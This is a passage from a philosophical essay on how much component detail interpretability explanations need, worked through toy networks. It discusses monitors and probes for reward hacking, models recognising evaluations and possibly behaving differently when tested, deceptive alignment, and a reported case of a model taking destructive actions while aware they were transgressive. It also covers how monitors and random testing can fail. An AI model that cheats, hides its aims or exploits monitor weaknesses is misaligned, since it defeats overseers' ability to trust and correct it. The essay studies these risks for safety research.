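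They conclude that the models represent jealousy as a weighted sum of the two factors, much as people do, with superiority as the trigger and relevance as the multiplier. These descriptions conflict, because in a sum relevance adds the same amount of jealousy whether or not the other person did better, while a multiplier has no effect until the trigger is present. The labels they gave the stories fit the multiplier, with 5 for both factors, 2 for superiority alone, and 1 for relevance alone or neither.

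Shou and Guan's evidence that the model adds the factors is that a linear formula fits its activations well. This is weak evidence because a sum can fit well even when the underlying rule isn't a sum. If the four kinds of story are equally common, the best possible sum accounts for 79% of the variation in the labels themselves, which don't follow an additive rule. Steering could test whether the model adds or multiplies the factors. If it adds them, steering towards relevance should raise its jealousy rating by about as much in stories where the other person also fails as in stories where she succeeds. If it multiplies them, steering should change the rating only in stories where she succeeds.

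## How much component detail different uses require

An engineer who wants to lower a model's ratings of jealousy may not care whether the model adds the two factors or multiplies them, as long as steering works, but a researcher who wants to predict its ratings of a new kind of story needs to know. How much an explanation must contain therefore seems to depend partly on what people want to do with it. Philosophers have mostly discussed the more general question of whether adding detail about a mechanism always improves an explanation.

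### Whether more detail is better

Some critics think the new mechanists must hold that more detail always makes an explanation better, since they explain things by taking them apart. The best explanation of a network would then be its weight file, which would be awkward. Carl Craver and David Kaplan deny holding this view. In 2011 they proposed that a model gives a constitutive explanation only if it reveals some details of the underlying mechanism. This rule excludes only models that restate the behaviour. As Siegel and Craver point out, it doesn't require every detail or rank models by how many they include.

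Craver and Kaplan hold that a detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant, and that its relevance depends on which contrast we want to explain. Suppose we ask why the thirteen-unit network answers no rather than yes to (1,0,0,0). The exact weight of −0.99 in its output unit is then irrelevant, because any number between −1 and 0 would give the same sixteen answers. But if we ask why $y$ is 0.01 rather than 0.5, that weight is most of the explanation.

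Craver still accepts an ideal of completeness. In correspondence described in *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he grants that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave details out. But the purpose of the ideal is unclear if perhaps nobody should try to reach it. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, avoid this difficulty by arguing that even an ideally complete explanation doesn't need maximal detail, because part of its purpose is to identify what produces a suitably general phenomenon. Their position fits neural networks better, since a network's exact weights often matter as little to its behaviour as the −0.99 does to the sixteen answers.

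Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, himself one of the new mechanists, argued in 2013 that some explanations can leave out the specifics of the parts and keep the pattern of connections. One of their examples is a small pattern that recurs in gene networks, in which gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when both are active. Y takes time to build up, so a long burst of X activates Z but a brief one does not. We can work this out without knowing what the genes are made of.

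This supports the causal-network view less than it may seem to, because the explanation still describes what Z does with its inputs. If either X or Y alone were enough to activate Z, Z would respond to the brief burst at once, even though the arrows would be the same.

### Changing a behaviour

Representation engineering is a family of methods for changing a model without first taking it apart. Researchers start from a property they care about, such as honesty, and look for a pattern across many neurons that goes with it. In a simple version, they average a layer's activations over prompts that have the property and over prompts that lack it, and subtract:

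$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{without}}$

Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations in a later run should strengthen the property, and subtracting it should weaken it.

In the small network, $(h_1, h_2)$ averages (0.5, 0.5) over the eight inputs whose first pair differs and (0, 0) over the other eight, so $\mathbf{v}$ is (0.5, 0.5). Adding $\mathbf{v}$ on the input (0,0,0,0) makes $p$ equal to 1 and changes the answer from yes to no. Subtracting it on (1,0,0,0) leaves the units at 0.5 and −0.5, which add to 0, and changes the answer from no to yes. An engineer can do this without knowing that $h_1$ and $h_2$ respond to opposite cases or how the second hidden layer works.

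She does have to test the change in more than one setting. On (0,0,1,0), adding $\mathbf{v}$ changes the answer from no to yes, the reverse of its effect on (0,0,0,0). She also has to look for side effects. In the network with four dots, for example, switching off the rescaling altered two behaviours at once. More tests can reveal both problems, so changing a behaviour takes little beyond what the causal-network view requires, as long as the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the changed model.

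Understanding why a change to a network worked can require more detail about its components. For the system card on Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the 2026 model's abilities and risks, Anthropic tried out interpretability methods as "practical tools". One worry was that the model might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that when researchers inhibited the model's representations of being in an evaluation, it cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions and misuse, while its results on other evaluations changed little.

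Anthropic offered two readings of this. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than the tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. The measured effect fits both readings, but they differ on what the representation does, so working out what the experiment implies for real use takes the kind of information that the component requirement demands. Mowshowitz thinks the second reading shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to check whether the same representations become active when real users attempt misuse.

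### Monitoring for a known state

A monitor checks for an internal state while the model works and raises an alarm when the state appears. Such monitors are becoming more important because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

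Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't represent the word. They use the comparison to warn that a probe can decode information the network doesn't represent. But the ripples are enough for someone who only wants to know which word went in. Similarly, a monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the state it is meant to detect, whether or not the network uses that signal.

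Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this idea to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Researchers at the company found an internal signal that accompanies the cheating and built probes to detect it in real time. The most important property of such a probe is its error rate on the runs it will monitor. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of every million runs, and a probe catches 99% of these but also raises an alarm in 0.1% of honest runs. It would catch 99 cheats and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. A description of the model's components wouldn't change this calculation.

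Components matter more if the model changes after someone has built the monitor. A probe on $h_1 - h_2$ can detect which of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is larger, although the small network never uses this information. If further training swapped the incoming weights of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the network's answers would stay the same, but the probe would be wrong whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ differed. A probe on $h_1 + h_2$ would still work, because the later units depend on that sum. Evidence that the network uses a signal is therefore a reason to expect a monitor of that signal to keep working, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

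Researchers may also not know in advance which states a monitor should detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe that it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

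Anthropic made a comparable claim about Claude Mythos 5. Its analyses indicated that while the model was carrying out some reckless or destructive actions, it was aware that they were transgressive. A monitor could use this signal whether or not "aware" is the right word, which is a question of construct validity.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose someone wants to use the thirteen-unit network on whole numbers from 0 to 199, although every input so far has contained only 0s and 1s. Experiments on the original sixteen inputs can't show whether the network will work on this wider range, because the comparing and counting networks agree on all sixteen. On (2,0,0,0), the comparing network computes $2 - 1.98 = 0.02$ and correctly outputs no, while the counting network computes $0.02 - 0.02 = 0$ and outputs yes.

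For the comparing network, the rules that its units follow settle the matter for all 1.6 billion possible inputs, ignoring rounding. If both pairs match, $y$ is 0. If only one pair differs, by an amount $d$, then $y = d - 0.99d = 0.01d$, which is above 0. If both pairs differ, call the larger difference $p$ and the smaller one $q$. The sum before the last ReLU is then

$(p - q) - 0.99(p + q) = 0.01p - 1.99q$

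This can't be above 0, because $p$ is at most 199 and $q$ is at least 1. So the network is always correct for numbers up to 199. The same rules predict that it starts to fail at 200. On (200,0,1,0), $y$ is $2 - 1.99 = 0.01$, and the network answers no although both pairs differ.

Nobody has rules this exact for a large language model, though Wang and colleagues' circuit did let them predict that repeating both names would confuse GPT-2. Other accounts have done worse on new inputs. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, writing for AI Frontiers in 2025, cite two examples. In a 2021 study of one neuron in BERT, the sentences that activated it most seemed to share a pattern, but it vanished in a different dataset. In a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers spent months finding a group of parts involved in one task, but those parts accounted for less of the model's performance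 when the task's format changed slightly.

These failures show that a plausible label is a poor substitute for a rule. To make predictions about new sentences, we need to know how a neuron computes its response, and we learn little about that from a description of what activates it on one dataset. Component descriptions may still be useful for prediction.

### Ruling out a capacity or an aim

Safety researchers often want to establish a negative, for instance that a model can't help anyone design a new weapon, or that it has no hidden aim. One can argue from this that they need a full list of components:

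1. To rule out a capacity, a researcher has to show that nothing in the model would produce it in any relevant situation.
2. A causal test covers only the variables she changes and the inputs she uses.
3. So a part she hasn't tested could carry the capacity.
4. So she needs a full list of the model's components and of what each one does.

If we add a fourteenth unit, $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 100)$, and the output unit adds $t$ to its sum, then $t$ is always 0 on the sixteen original inputs. Ablating it or patching it from another of those runs therefore changes nothing. But on (101,101,0,0), $t$ is 1 and the network wrongly answers no. A researcher could discover this by forcing $t$ above 0, but under Craver and colleagues' matching requirement she would disregard that test, because $t$ never takes such a value in the runs she is studying. Someone who lists every unit with its rule will find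 $t$ at once.

Step 3 is right, but step 4 doesn't follow from it, because a researcher can sometimes rule out a capacity by examining a single layer. For example, in the original thirteen-unit network, no later unit can respond differently to a first pair of (0,0) than to one of (1,1), because the first hidden layer's activations are the same for both. This shortcut will rarely work for language models, because Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that their layers usually keep different inputs distinct.

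A common objection is that no list of components is ever complete. Even the best attribution graphs contain error terms, and biologists have no full list of the parts of a cell. *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (Baetu, 2015) proposes demonstrating completeness by simulating the known parts mathematically and checking whether they are sufficient to produce the phenomenon. This works for a phenomenon someone has already observed. For example, ten directions were enough for addition in the network that adds on a circle. But the rest of that network might still be able to do something else, and a researcher who wants to rule out a hidden capacity needs to know what that is.

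In practice, laboratories rule out capacities by testing what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It cites the model's modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1 and several remaining weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. On cyberattacks, Anthropic says only that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities.

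Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes an example of such judgements from the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but he doubts that this method will give warning before somebody finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses.

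Mowshowitz rejects another negative finding in the same card, about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated the speedup at about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two reasonably close in capability. A full list of the model's components wouldn't settle this dispute, because the speedup also depends on the company.

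### Bounds in place of lists

A researcher can also support the claim that a model rarely fails by testing it on random inputs, which requires no knowledge of its components. If the model fails on a share $r$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all pass is $(1-r)^n$. When all $n$ tests do pass, the researcher can be 95% confident that $r$ is below roughly $3/n$, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

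Random testing is often good enough for accidents, but not for attacks. If the inputs to the comparing network range from 0 to 200, it fails on 1,600 of about 1.63 billion possible combinations, or roughly one in a million. A researcher who tries 3,000 of them at random will almost certainly see no failure, and her 0.1% bound on the failure rate will be correct. But anyone who knows that the network fails on (200,0,1,0) can make it fail every time.

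A model with a hidden aim may behave differently when it recognises a test, so its test results may not represent what it does in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that standard behavioural safety measures aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The survey also says that current mechanistic methods may not be sufficient. Looking inside a model is therefore more valuable for ruling out a hidden aim than for ruling out a capacity, but nobody has yet demonstrated that it can show whether a model has such an aim.

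Compact proofs combine the two approaches. A researcher uses what she knows about a network's mechanism to prove a bound on its performance over a whole set of inputs, and a better understanding can make the proof shorter. The argument about whole numbers up to 199 is a tiny example, since three cases replaced 1.6 billion separate checks. The only facts it needed about the units were their rules. The first compact proofs covered very small transformers, so they are far from ruling out an aim in a large language model.

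### The case against the mechanistic programme

Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers should scale down mechanistic work and study models from the top down, as representation engineering does. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no part shows by itself. They say researchers should begin with high-level patterns, just as meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule. They also argue that a short explanation of a huge model has to leave out rare cases, where the risks often are.

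The example of meteorology supports them less than they suggest. Weather models divide the atmosphere into large cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring ones. These cells meet the component requirement because they are parts with activities and an organisation, and parts need not be as small as possible. The point about rare cases is a good one, but it also applies to representation engineering, because a direction averaged over many prompts discards what is unusual about each of them.

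Hendrycks and Hiscott add that removing entire layers often leaves a model's behaviour much the same, which they take as a sign that components reveal little in isolation. The compensation that McGrath and colleagues found partly explains this. They found it by measuring what individual layers contribute, which is the kind of research Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale down.

Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps, some of which barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. Mechanistic interpretability took its name partly to set itself apart from saliency methods, so that failure isn't really its own, but the failure of sparse autoencoders is. At Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple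 baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Even so, "roughly nonexistent" was harsh in 2025, and it is harder to defend now that Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs in a safety assessment, though such uses fall far short of a full account of any model.

### Usefulness and explanatory virtues

Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and during that year it moved towards judging methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. Anthropic's team has since changed its focus too. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to decompose models into components and describe how these interact, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. It also studies models at several levels of abstraction.

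Judging explanations by their usefulness is appealing because researchers can test whether one probe catches more cheating than another, but they have no known correct explanations to compare against. However, a method can be useful even if the explanation behind it is false. For instance, an engineer who judges explanations only by whether edits succeed may accept a false account of where a model stored a fact.

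In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give usefulness a smaller role. They want criteria for choosing between rival explanations, partly because two groups had published incompatible accounts of how the same model does the same task. They call a property of explanations a virtue if it reliably indicates truth. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation $E$ assigns to the data its author already had, $P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E)$. Fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later data, $P(\mathbf{x}_I \mid E)$. They count usefulness on a practical task as one kind of fruitfulness.

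A list of the small network's sixteen answers has an accuracy of 1. If we treat yes and no as equally likely on any new input, the list's fruitfulness on ten new inputs is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001. The rules for the units also have an accuracy of 1, and their fruitfulness is 1 because they predict every new answer.

Another virtue is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation connects observations. Suppose we think that two tasks depend on the same part of a model, but we don't know whether that part works. We would then give the model an even chance of passing each task, and expect it to pass both or fail both. If it passes both, our explanation gave that result a probability of 1/2, whereas treating the tasks as unrelated would have given it 1/4. The co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, or 1 bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability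 researchers neglect this virtue, along with simplicity and general laws.

They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit to it would raise the score

$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$

where $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. The score penalises exceptions that somebody adds only to rescue a failing explanation, which is sensible in most of science. But it can also remove an exception that matters for safety. Suppose a researcher has tested the comparing network on 3,000 random inputs from 0 to 200. The simple account, that the network answers no when exactly one pair differs, will almost certainly fit every result. Adding "except when one difference is 200 and the other is 1" makes the account more complex without making it fit the data any better, so the score falls. Someone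 who has to defend the network against attackers would still want the exception.
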